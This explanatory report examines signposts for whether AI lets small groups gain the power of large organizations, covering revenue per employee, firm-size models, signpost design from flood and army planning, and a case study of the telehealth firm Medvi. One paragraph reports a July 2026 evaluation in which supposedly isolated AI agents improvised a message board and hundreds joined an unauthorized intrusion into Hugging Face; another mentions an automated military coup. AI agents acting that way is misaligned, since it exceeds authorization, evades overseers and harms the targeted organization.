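# Signposts for tracking whether small groups are gaining the power of large organizations

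## What is being tracked: small groups and the power of large organizations

Running a big business, managing large sums of money or winning a national election has usually taken a large staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that, because software that writes code, answers customers or drafts advertisements does work that organizations would otherwise hire people to do. If a few people can now do what once took thousands, the change should begin to appear in ordinary statistics, such as companies' revenue per employee. A signpost is a measurement that analysts track because a change in it would show that an important assumption no longer holds.

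When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging company WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million monthly users. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, treat it as a forerunner of the companies they expect AI to produce. But the sale took place years before AI systems could do a programmer's work, so a small staff serving a huge number of users isn't proof that AI is responsible. WhatsApp also ended up as part of a large company. Better evidence would be such cases becoming more frequent, or spreading beyond software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

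### Small group and large-organization power

A small group is a few people who direct an activity, at most some dozens, counting everyone they pay to work on it. A founder with three colleagues and four hundred contractors therefore does not run a small group, and neither does a candidate who employs six people and hires an agency that puts two hundred on the job. The count excludes the staff of suppliers that sell the same service to everybody, so an AI company's staff do not count towards its customers' headcount, just as a power company's engineers do not count towards a bakery's. As a result, a group can look small and independent while relying entirely on one supplier.

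Large-organization power is the ability to produce, own, persuade or compel on a scale that has usually required hundreds or thousands of staff. Producing covers both goods and services, and owning includes managing assets. Persuading means winning votes, customers or public opinion, and compelling means making people act against their will through law, police or armed force. Organizations often have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an investment fund with thirty staff can own billions in shares and have no influence on an election.

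Six proposed indicators bear on this power. Revenue per employee, small firms' share of the economy, and the share of economic activity run by AI agents all concern producing. Small firms' share compares small producers with large ones. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Their share of activity measures how much work agents do in place of people, but not whose agents do it. Assets per employee concerns owning, and the accounts and payments that agents hold concern owning or at least controlling money. Election wins by small campaign teams concern persuading and, through it, compelling, because whoever wins office can use the powers of the state. A seventh indicator, the pace of rules on identity and AI agents, measures how fast governments and other rule-makers respond. A group could gain any of the four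 abilities without that pace changing.

The signposts in this set are weakest at tracking the power to compel people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes an automated military coup as one route to power. In such a coup, someone gains control of enough military AI systems to take over a country without soldiers' cooperation. Revenue per employee and the other five signposts seem unlikely to move before an event like that.

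### What size buys and what it costs

Size gives organizations power because people who work in parallel finish sooner and people who specialize do their own piece better. The gain from specializing rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Coordination gets harder as a group grows. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and that counts every pair twice. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a staff ten times as large has more than 120 times as many pairs.

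Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and no organization keeps that many conversations going. It appoints managers instead, and if each person except the head reports to one manager, there are only 49 reporting lines. But managers cost money, each handoff loses some of what the last person knew, and departments begin to pursue their own interests. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist and why one firm doesn't do everything, and economists since then have looked for the answer in problems like these.

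Large organizations also need workers who are willing to do the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours points out that whoever leads such an undertaking must convince its workers that it is good, or at least acceptable. A leader who replaces the workers with AI no longer has to pay or persuade them.

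### Smaller firms or giant ones

Cheaper coordination could make firms larger or smaller. Researchers have argued for both effects, relying almost entirely on theoretical models and very little on data.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) expects smaller teams. In this model, a team of n people needs time T(n) = cE/n + (β + γτ)n to finish a task, where E is the number of decisions in the task and c is the human effort that each decision still takes. β is the time it takes to keep one more person in step with the rest, τ is how many times more each person produces with AI agents, and γ is the time it takes to fit that output to everyone else's work. The first part of the formula shrinks as the team grows and the second part rises, so the task takes the least time with a team of √(cE/(β + γτ)) people. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang's numbers give a best team of 100 people without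 AI and about 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. Most of the fall comes from a lower c, which alone would cut the best team to about 32 because there is less human work to share out. The rest comes from the extra output that colleagues must absorb from one another.

Liang chose these numbers to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate them. The calculation also assumes a task of fixed size. If firms respond to AI by attempting tasks thirty times larger, the best team size under the same formula is again 100.

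Klein and Wieczorek reach a similar forecast by looking at links between firms. When every provider of a service has to fit its systems to every other provider's, the number of links grows with the number of pairs. When all of them connect to one shared protocol, fifty providers need only fifty links, so a company can buy work it used to do itself from many tiny specialists. The argument holds only while checking the work stays cheap. If each provider's output has to agree with every other's, as in a bank's core ledger, the outputs again have to be reconciled pair by pair. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect small specialists to do well where knowledge changes fast, as in law, medicine and software, and larger firms in steadier fields such as logistics. They also expect a handful of enormous "orchestrators" that route the work. Both founded a company that sells into the market they describe,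 and they have not tested the forecast against data on firm sizes.

AI agents could instead favor large firms. Coase asked what stops a firm from growing until it does everything, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that the obstacles seem to be human limits. People can pass on only part of what they know, and they tend to shirk. Software agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to build them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh add that costs may keep falling as a firm grows, because its agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm can copy the improvement to all of them at once. Cheaper coordination would also let one firm maintain skills for many industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the economy then shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few very large ones. They present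 this as a possibility, and note that a large firm need not have power over prices.

Koh has since modeled both outcomes together in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which separates competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (skill at working with others). In the paper's worked example, the best size of a firm is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y is the average coordination score of its members. Better task skills raise output per worker but do not change the best size. A coordination score of 0.75 gives a firm of 6, 0.95 gives 34, and 0.99 gives 174. At 1 the limit disappears, and in a large enough market one giant firm takes over. In the paper's scenario for the economy, firms may first shrink, as managers do more with agents, and then grow abruptly once AI coordination passes a threshold.

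AI agents still seem to be well short of coordinating at the scale of a giant firm. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. They also count a July 2026 incident in a cybersecurity evaluation as a breakdown. Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorized intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did abandon their assigned work, but hundreds of them also organized themselves without a manager, which is uncomfortably close to the skill that a giant firm would need.

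The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Liang counts only people, while Imas and colleagues count people and copies of AI together. The giant firm they describe consists of AI. A company with twenty people and a hundred thousand AI agents would be a very large firm in their model and a small team in Liang's. It would meet the definition of a small group and hold the power of a large organization.

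*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) is relevant to how many AI agents a group of twenty people can direct. It models managers and their pay inside a firm and does not address firm size, but the coordination friction it describes also applies to a person directing AI agents. In the model, easier coordination can either spread benefits or concentrate them, depending largely on whether AI helps all managers about equally or helps the most skilled ones most. In the second case, the best managers take on larger teams sooner, and the gap between their pay and other managers' pay widens. The outcome also depends on whether easier coordination makes new work worth doing. If it does not, larger teams mostly mean fewer managers.

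The remaining condition is how much of a manager's time each subordinate still needs for decisions that AI cannot take over. Suppose an editor can handle three reporters. If AI can eliminate all the time spent on coordination, a moderate amount of AI lets the editor handle twenty. If each reporter still needs a fifth of the original attention, the same amount of AI raises the number only to ten, and no amount can raise it past about seventeen. With the same ceiling, five people could direct about eighty AI agents, far too few to replace a staff of thousands. The ceiling also affects whether the best managers keep their lead. If it is the same for everyone, the others catch up. The lead lasts if the best managers also need less time per decision or if there is no ceiling. Farach assumed these minimum times, and nobody has yet measured them inside firms. They may matter more to the prospects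 of small groups than anything else in these models.

### Absolute gain, relative gain, and insiders

The claim that AI is giving small groups the power of large organizations can mean three different things. It can mean that small groups can do more than they could before, which is an absolute gain. It can mean that they are catching up with large organizations, which is a relative gain. Or it can mean that a few insiders, such as the heads of an AI company, are gaining power over everyone else.

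Liang's formula shows how absolute and relative gains can differ. For the task of 5,000 decisions, five people need about 1,000 units of time without AI and about 108 with the strongest agents, an absolute gain of more than nine times. Five people with agents even beat fifty without them, who need 125. But fifty people can buy agents too, and then they need only 85. The large team is still about a quarter faster, down from eight times as fast without AI, so on these invented numbers the small team also makes a relative gain but does not reach parity. In a real economy the large organization might also have better data or more money for computing, and the gap could widen while everyone became more productive.

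Insiders are a separate case because they have access to better AI systems. 80,000 Hours argues that AI will especially empower those who have the best systems. Companies already use some models that they do not release, and access could narrow further if the models become more dangerous or competition weakens. An AI company that automates its own research might get far ahead of its rivals. But 80,000 Hours also says that strong commercial competition could keep capable models available to everyone and even out differences between people. Insiders' power is hard to measure by headcount. The head of an AI company with several thousand employees does not lead a small group, and that person's power could grow a great deal before AI replaced enough staff to noticeably change any headcount figure.

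The same revenue per employee can fit all three claims. Suppose a ten-person firm, the kind Klein and Wieczorek imagine, earns $100 million a year, or $10 million per employee. If the same ten people earned $10 million five years earlier, they have made an absolute gain. Whether they have also made a relative gain depends on their rivals. If a competitor with 5,000 staff grew from $1 billion to $10 billion over those years, its revenue is still a hundred times larger, and the dollar gap between them has grown tenfold. If the competitor's revenue had stayed at $1 billion, the small firm would have gone from a hundredth of it to a tenth.

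The firm's bills might support the third claim. Klein and Wieczorek concede that such small firms prosper only if AI model suppliers do not take the surplus through their prices. A firm that pays $70 million of its $100 million in revenue to its model supplier still reports $10 million in revenue per employee, the same as a firm that keeps the money.

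## What makes an indicator early and hard to fake

Even an accurate figure for revenue per employee may not show whether small groups are gaining the power of large organizations. Military planners had the same problem in the late 1980s, when they tried to say which events would show that a long-range plan was failing. The idea of a signpost comes from their work.

### From army doctrine to flood defenses

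RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed assumption-based planning while helping the US Army plan how it would fight 25 to 30 years later. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Planners write down the assumptions behind a plan, pick out the ones that plausible events could overturn, and define signposts for each of those. A signpost can be a single event or a measured threshold. Planners then choose actions that influence whether each assumption holds and actions that prepare for its failure. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name, written for planners of all kinds, gives the example of a dinner date. A plan to eat on a restaurant's patio depends on dry weather, and a morning forecast of rain is a signpost because there is still time to move the dinner indoors.

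The 1993 report also describes how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement that limited the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market, and Shell's planners worried that better relations with Moscow would end the limit. They worked out what a Soviet opening would look like and who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, years before the limit came into doubt.

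Few signposts are that clear. One Army assumption was that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper, so the planners looked for signs that the United Nations was taking over. Dewar and colleagues concluded that one UN intervention would prove little and that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt, so someone has to judge how many cases are enough.

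In adaptive planning for climate and floods, planners make that judgment in advance. Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, describes a method that he and others first outlined in 2001. It gives each signpost a trigger, the level at which planners take an action they have already prepared. Walker lists plans of this general kind for the Thames Estuary, the Rhine delta, New York and New Zealand. A trigger stops people from moving the threshold once they have seen the reading, though it doesn't make the evidence less ambiguous. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) adds a signal, a level that is reached before the trigger. In its example of flooding in New Zealand, planners could count how often the sea reaches a set height within a monitoring period.

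### Relevance and observability

Raising a levee is expensive, so flood planners need to know beforehand whether a signpost will work. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, proposed criteria based on information theory. Planners want to know about some uncertain condition, such as whether a river has become more dangerous. They choose a quantity that bears on it, for example the size of the flood that comes once in ten years, and estimate that quantity from data, perhaps from the highest flow in each of the last thirty years. Relevance is how closely the chosen quantity follows the uncertain condition. Observability is how accurately and precisely the data reveal the chosen quantity. Raso and colleagues combine them in one expression:

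Informativeness = relevance × observability

The multiplication sign is shorthand for a sum over possibilities. If λ is the uncertain condition, δ the chosen quantity and d the data, then, in slightly simplified notation, P(λ|d) = ∫ P(λ|δ) P(δ|d) dδ. P(δ|d) describes observability, and noisy data spread it over many values of δ. P(λ|δ) describes relevance, and it barely changes with δ if the chosen quantity has little to do with the condition. In either case the planners' beliefs barely change, so even perfect data about an irrelevant quantity would not help them.

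Observability has two parts, accuracy (freedom from systematic error) and precision (freedom from random scatter). A business survey that always leaves out contractors will give headcounts that are precise but too low.

The most relevant quantity is often the slowest to observe. A hundred-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, so the chance of seeing at least one in thirty years of records is 26 percent. If the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, that chance is still only 45 percent, so thirty years of records would barely distinguish the two risks. The study of small groups has the same problem. A ten-person campaign winning a national election is close to what one wants to know about, but national elections come years apart.

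Raso and colleagues tested the trade-off on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger, treating records up to 2013 as if an adaptive plan had begun in 1985. The levees held flows of up to 2,000 cubic meters a second, and the city would raise them to hold 2,700 if floods became more frequent than once in 25 years. One signpost was the average of each year's highest flow over the previous 15 years, and the other was the single highest flow of the previous 25 years. In their statistical model, the average was fairly steady but hardly responded when peak flows became more erratic without becoming higher overall. The maximum responded to both more erratic and higher peak flows, but it was much noisier.

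In the actual records, the average began to climb in 1997, while the maximum stayed below every candidate trigger value until 2010. Raso and colleagues call the average an early warning and the maximum a confirmation. The warning was weaker than those dates suggest, because nobody watching in 1997 could have known that the climb would continue, and the average didn't pass its highest trigger value until 2012, the year the maximum also gave a confident signal.

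A set of signposts should also be complete and parsimonious, meaning that it covers every uncertainty that could make the plan fail and uses as few signposts as possible. One signpost can cover several uncertainties when they all call for the same response. For example, a city that would raise its levees whether heavier rain or new pavement caused higher river flows can monitor the river alone. Signposts that always move together add little, and analysts who combine them can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The signposts for small-group power are incomplete because they cover the power to compel mainly through elections.

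Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, added criteria that concern the people who must act. They developed them for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national effort to prevent flooding and secure fresh water. Measurability means people can observe the signpost and its critical value. Timeliness means the signal leaves enough time to prepare and respond, and reliability means few false alarms and few missed ones. Convincibility is the signpost's ability to persuade those who must act, and institutional connectivity is how well it fits the way responsible bodies make decisions. A Dutch water authority can respond to a rising river, but it is much less clear who would respond to a jump in revenue per employee, or how.

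### Early signs and late ones

Economists who follow recessions sort indicators by when they move. Building permits usually fall before the economy does, which makes them a leading indicator. Payroll employment falls along with the economy and is a coincident indicator. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

Haasnoot and colleagues similarly distinguish signposts near the cause of a change, which usually move earlier and contain less noise, from signposts that record its effects. The Dutch therefore plan to watch the global average sea level as well as the level on their own coast. They also plan to count alarms at the storm-surge barriers as well as closures, because alarms are more frequent. Haasnoot and colleagues also simulated a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of the simulated records, the yearly rainfall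 deficit showed a statistically significant trend by some point between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took about ten years longer.

Effects are often more convincing indicators than causes, because they are what people care about and because a cause can fail to produce the expected effect. AI agents might become able to run a company's accounts without firms adopting them, or firms might adopt them and keep the same staff. In either case, an indicator of what agents can do would have moved early without predicting a change in staffing. Whether an indicator is early also depends on the change being tracked. Revenue per employee probably lags behind improvements in AI tools, since firms need time to reorganize, but it might lead a change in who has political influence.

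How early an indicator must be depends on the response. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption could fail, how well observers can foresee the failure, and how long a response would take. If the best signpost moves three years before the change it warns of, and a new law takes five years to pass and enforce, governments that wait for the signpost will be late. They would have to start on the law now or find a faster response.

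*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to look for early signs of large changes caused by AI. Experts list the milestones that must come before a change and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes easier. The researchers then look for "canaries," which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that everything later must pass through.

Cremer and Whittlestone use voter manipulation as one example. They suggest asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. One answer might be that voters stop chatting once they realize they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that better bots require, and as a possible canary they give sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinion and emotion in text. Chatbots have since become fluent, so this barrier has largely gone. A small campaign could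 therefore do more than before, but somebody still has to check whether small campaigns are winning.

Cremer and Whittlestone's more detailed illustration concerns AI that performs at the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks. It draws on interviews with 25 experts about the limits of current methods, but Cremer and Whittlestone decided for themselves how the milestones connect, and they present the graph as a demonstration. They acknowledge that the method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows. If one advance unlocks the rest within weeks, the warning is useless. They favor a low bar for calling something a canary because they consider wasted monitoring a smaller mistake than a missed warning. A low bar is reasonable when the response is a public debate, but much less so when the response is costly or hard to undo.

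### Readings that someone wants to produce

Dewar and colleagues treated deception as a serious problem, giving the examples of an enemy who sends false messages, a bank robber with an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. They preferred signposts that are hard to fake, but their Army examples suggest that these can be hard to interpret, as UN peacekeeping was. Technology demonstrations gave fairly clear evidence about foreign weapons, but a government could stage them.

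Flood planners could mostly ignore the risk that people would fake an indicator. Haasnoot and colleagues call a signpost reliable if random variation rarely produces a wrong signal, and the criteria of Raso and colleagues also concern noise, bias and ambiguity. Monitoring a river does not change its level. Even the Dutch signposts that involve people are mostly safe, since farmers buy sprinklers to water crops and have no reason to influence the agency that counts the sprinklers.

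Company founders have reasons to exaggerate how much their small teams can do. A startup that appears to earn millions with five people may raise money on better terms, and a company that sells AI agents benefits when customers believe that agents already do a great deal of business. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a social statistic influences decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Schools judged by test scores, for example, start teaching to the test.

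An indicator can become misleading without anyone lying. If investors begin to reward high revenue per employee, a firm can raise that ratio by moving its customer-service staff to an outside agency, even though the same people do the same work. This is one reason to count everyone a group pays, as the definition of a small group does.

Work on costly signaling explains when observers can trust a reading that the sender wants them to see. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see which workers are productive. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education teaches nothing, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would raise any worker's wage by 1. Less productive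 workers don't get the education because it would cost them 1.5, while more productive workers do because it costs them only 0.75. Employers can then rely on the diploma to identify more productive workers. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for animal displays in 1975. A peacock's long tail is a credible sign of strength because a weak bird would struggle to survive with one.

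The same condition applies to a signpost. A reading is trustworthy if producing it is worthwhile for groups that have the power and not for groups that lack it. Let B be what a group gains when others believe it has the power, and let c₁ and c₀ be the resources needed to produce the reading with and without the power. The condition is then c₁ < B < c₀.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a startup gains $5 million in better funding terms if investors believe its revenue figures. A social media post costs almost nothing whether the figures are true or false, so investors learn almost nothing from it. An audit might cost an honest firm $200,000. A firm without the revenue would have to forge contracts, deceive the auditor and risk prosecution, which its founder might regard as a $20 million cost. Because that exceeds the $5 million gain, the audited figure is credible. If being believed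 were worth $50 million, forgery would be worthwhile. The cost of faking an indicator therefore has to be compared with the gain, and an indicator that was reliable when nobody cared about it can become unreliable even if it is measured in the same way.

Groups that have this power may also prefer to hide it, for example to avoid regulation or attention from rivals. The condition then fails because the groups that could honestly produce the reading do not benefit from doing so.

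### Invented, inflated and misattributed readings

A reading can mislead because someone invented it, because its definition inflates it, or because it is true but has a different cause.

A firm can invent a reading by forging sales, and the owner of several accounts can do so by paying money back and forth between them, which is known as wash trading. Outside records are the main defense, because the forger must then deceive a bank, a tax office or a customer as well as the reader.

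An indicator can be inflated even when every underlying fact is real. A company that earned $1 million in December can announce a run rate of $12 million, even if it booked only $3 million that year. A firm with $20 million in revenue, ten employees and ninety full-time contractors earns $2 million per employee but $200,000 per person, and an auditor could confirm both figures. Fixing the definition before the readings come in, and applying it to every firm in every year, helps.

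An accurate number credited to the wrong cause is harder to catch than an invented or inflated one. WhatsApp did have a tiny staff in 2014, but AI was not the reason. A small oil company's revenue per employee doubles if the price of oil doubles. Audits, better definitions and other ways of making numbers harder to fake don't help, because the numbers are correct. Analysts need a comparison, such as whether similar firms that use little AI improved as much over the same years. In Raso and colleagues' terms, invention and inflation damage observability, while a wrong cause is a failure of relevance.

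### How much one reading should change a belief

All these failures make a reading more likely to appear when the power is absent. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading supports the hypothesis that the group has the power. It is the probability of the reading if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an analyst believes that 100 of 1,000 small groups have the power of a large organization, and that a certain indicator reading appears in 80 percent of groups with that power and 40 percent of groups without it. The reading then appears in 80 groups with the power and 360 without it, so 18 percent of the groups that show it have the power. If the reading appears in only 5 percent of groups without the power, 45 of them show it, and the share rises to 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. The likelihood ratio is 2 in the first case and 16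 in the second. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives new odds of 2 to 9 in the first case and 16 to 9 in the second.

An indicator could become weaker evidence over time. If founders learn that investors reward a certain reading, the share of ordinary firms that show it might rise from 5 to 40 percent. An analyst who still treated that reading as a strong sign would be 64 percent confident when 18 percent was justified.

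Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every true case. If 40 percent of other groups trigger an indicator, then even one that catches every powerful group raises the probability only to 22 percent. A stricter indicator, triggered by only 40 percent of powerful groups and 5 percent of the others, raises it to 47 percent, but it misses 60 in 100 powerful groups, at least for a while. A hundred-year flood is also weak evidence, because at least one in thirty years is only about 1.75 times as likely on the river whose danger has doubled.

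Haasnoot and colleagues would let a weak signal prompt research and preparation, but they say large investments such as flood defenses usually need a stronger one. They suggest treating a significance level below 5 percent as a strong signal, 5 to 15 percent as moderate and 15 to 25 percent as weak. They also make the common mistake of reading the 5 percent level as a 95 percent probability that the record has changed, when it is the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the test catches 80 percent of real changes and the prior probability of a change is 10 percent, a signal makes a change 64 percent probable, as in the calculation above. The mistake does little harm with climate change, for which the prior is already high, but it could do a lot of harm with small-group power.

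A missing reading also lowers the odds that a group has the power, but by less if groups can hide the reading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 groups have the power, and the reading appears in 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Then 875 groups show no reading, and 20 of them, or 2.3 percent, have the power. If half of the powerful groups that would have shown the reading hide it, 915 groups show no reading, and 60 of them, or 6.6 percent, have the power.

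## Revenue and assets per employee

Revenue per employee is a company's revenue over some period divided by the number of people who work for it. Assets per employee is what a company owns, manages or is worth, divided by the same headcount. Deciding what to count in each figure is harder than the division, because founders, accountants and journalists count differently, and their choices can change the result a hundredfold.

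### What goes into revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period under accounting rules. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds the past year's booked revenue when a company is growing. In February 2026 Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, said that its run rate was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. If revenue grows tenfold over a year at a steady rate, the year's total is (1 − 1/10)/ln 10, or about 39 percent, of the run rate at the year's end. By that estimate Anthropic had earned about $5.5 billion over the preceding twelve months. With an assumed staff of 3,000, its revenue per employee was $4.7 million using the run rate, or $1.8 million using the estimated revenue for those twelve months.

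Revenue can also include money that a company passes on to someone else. Under the accounting rules, a seller that controls a product before the customer gets it records the whole price as revenue, while a seller that only arranges the sale records its commission. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, reported about $24.1 billion in revenue for 2024, but about $10 billion of that came from customers buying bitcoin through the app. Its revenue was $2.1 million for each of its 11,372 employees, while its gross profit, which excludes the cost of the bitcoin and other direct costs, was about $0.8 million each. Startups that build on other companies' AI models raise the same problem, since part of what their customers pay goes to the model supplier.

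### Who counts as an employee

Company headcounts usually leave out contractors and the staff of outside agencies. Surge AI sells human-labeled data to AI laboratories, and Reuters reported in 2025 that its revenue the year before was more than $1 billion. It had a little over 100 employees, or about $9 million in revenue per employee, but contractors did most of the labeling. Assuming their hours added up to 5,000 full-time jobs, revenue per full-time worker was about $200,000.

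People can also do work that a company attributes to AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million by claiming that its AI completed purchases for customers. According to the prosecutors, workers in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

The revenue and the headcount in the ratio should cover the same work. Two sensible measures are revenue divided by all workers on the job, including those of suppliers, and revenue minus payments to suppliers, divided by the company's own workers. The usual headline figure divides full revenue by the company's own workers, so it includes the suppliers' work but leaves out their workers.

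### Startups, laboratories and software firms

The startup figures below are the companies' own statements, several reported by TechCrunch, and nobody outside the companies has published an audit of them. The figures for large firms come from their annual reports.

| Company | Date | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (presentation software) | November 2025 | $100 million run rate | about 50 | $2.0 million |
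| Lovable (app-building tool) | July 2025 | $100 million run rate | 45 | $2.2 million |
| Lovable | March 2026 | $400 million run rate | 146 | $2.7 million |
| Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor) | November 2025 | $1 billion run rate | about 300 | $3.3 million |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion run rate | 3,000 (assumed) | $4.7 million |
| Salesforce | year to January 2025 | $37.9 billion booked | 76,453 | $0.5 million |
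| Microsoft | year to June 2025 | $281.7 billion booked | 228,000 | $1.2 million |
| Meta | 2022 | $116.6 billion booked | 86,482 | $1.3 million |
| Meta | 2025 | $201.0 billion booked | 78,865 | $2.5 million |

The young AI companies earn four to seven times as much per employee as Salesforce, though comparing run rates with booked revenue exaggerates the gap. Meta, with almost 79,000 staff, earns about as much per employee as they do. Lovable is the most informative case because it appears twice. Its run rate quadrupled in eight months, but its staff more than tripled, so its run rate per employee rose by only about a fifth. If AI could do most of what new employees do, a company that sells AI tools would have little reason to hire that fast. With 146 people, Lovable is also no longer a small group.

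Large companies have also raised their revenue per employee, and AI is only one possible reason. Meta's had already reached $2.2 million in 2024, after the company cut about 21,000 jobs and its advertising business recovered. Nvidia's rose from about $1.0 million in the year to January 2023 to $3.6 million two years later, because customers wanted its AI chips and would pay high prices for them.

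Layoffs can change the figure quickly, as they did at Block. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a cut from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 and gave AI tools as the reason. Block had made about $10 billion in gross profit in 2025. If gross profit stays at that level, the cut raises gross profit per employee from about $1.0 million to $1.7 million. Dorsey may be right that AI can fill the gap, but Block had 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 three years later, so part of the cut may undo earlier hiring. It would be better evidence for his claim if Block kept growing without rehiring or shifting the work to contractors.

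### Medvi: $401 million and two employees

The most extreme widely reported figure for revenue per employee comes from Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Its main products are compounded copies of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of Ozempic and Zepbound. Pharmacies mix compounded drugs themselves, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve them. The New York Times published an admiring profile of Medvi on April 2, 2026, and Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* (2026) quotes much of it and attacks it. According to the profile, Matthew Gallagher started Medvi from his house in Los Angeles in two months, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which he used to write software and website copy, make advertisements, answer customers and analyze the business. Medvi had 300 customers after a month. In 2025,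 its first full year, it made $401 million in sales, and the Times reported that it was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026.

Gallagher's only employee was his brother Elliot. Counting both of them, Medvi's $401 million in revenue comes to $200 million per employee, about eighty times Meta's figure. The Times called Medvi a $1.8 billion company in its headline, but that number was a projection from early 2026 sales. According to the article, Medvi had no outside investors and no official valuation.

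The sales figure is fairly credible, because the Times said it had seen Medvi's accounts and verified revenue and profit. But Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, mentions a search-traffic specialist who thought the website drew far too few visitors for such sales and an accountant who wanted a proper audit.

The employee count is the weaker part of Medvi's revenue-per-employee figure because it leaves out the contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies that Medvi also paid. Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026) describes Medvi as a middleman that kept the marketing and the website and outsourced the medicine.

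Outside marketers also did part of Medvi's marketing. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) reviews the court cases involving Medvi, including a suit by The Offer, a Canadian affiliate marketer. Affiliates advertise a seller's products and collect a fee for each customer they bring in. The Offer claims that it drove "tens of millions of dollars in revenues to Medvi per month." At $20 million a month, the lowest figure consistent with that claim, the eight months to August 2025 would come to $160 million, or 40 percent of the year's sales. The Offer was suing for unpaid fees, so it had a reason to stress its importance. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising.

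The number of people who did the work is not public, so any estimate needs assumptions. Medvi reported 250,000 customers at the end of 2025. If it averaged half as many over the year, each paid about $267 a month. If each customer also took one hour of a clinician's time during the year, and each monthly parcel took fifteen minutes of pharmacy, shipping and support work, the total would be 500,000 hours, or the work of about 280 full-time workers. The table adds an assumed 50 contractors and agency staff, and also shows the results if the 280 should be 140 or 560.

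| People counted | Workers | Sales per worker in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The two brothers | 2 | $200 million |
| With contractors and agencies | 52 | $7.7 million |
| With 140 workers at partner firms | 192 | $2.1 million |
| With 280 workers at partner firms | 332 | $1.2 million |
| With 560 workers at partner firms | 612 | $0.7 million |

Hims & Hers, a much larger, publicly traded competitor, had just under $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025 and about 2,400 employees, or roughly $1 million per employee. Under the middle assumption, Medvi and its partners had about the same revenue per employee.

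One can argue for leaving out the partners' staff, because OpenLoop sells much the same service to many storefronts, and a small group's headcount excludes suppliers that serve everyone. That leaves 52 people, but payments to those suppliers must then also be subtracted from sales. If half of Medvi's sales went to them, the remainder would be about $3.9 million per worker, which is high but comparable to the figures for the startups in the earlier table.

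The Times put Medvi's 2025 net profit at about $65 million, a margin of 16.2 percent. Gallagher, the sole owner, collected that profit from work that perhaps several hundred people did, so Medvi is better evidence about how much one owner can earn than about how much one person can produce. Owners of brands that outsource their manufacturing were profiting this way long before AI.

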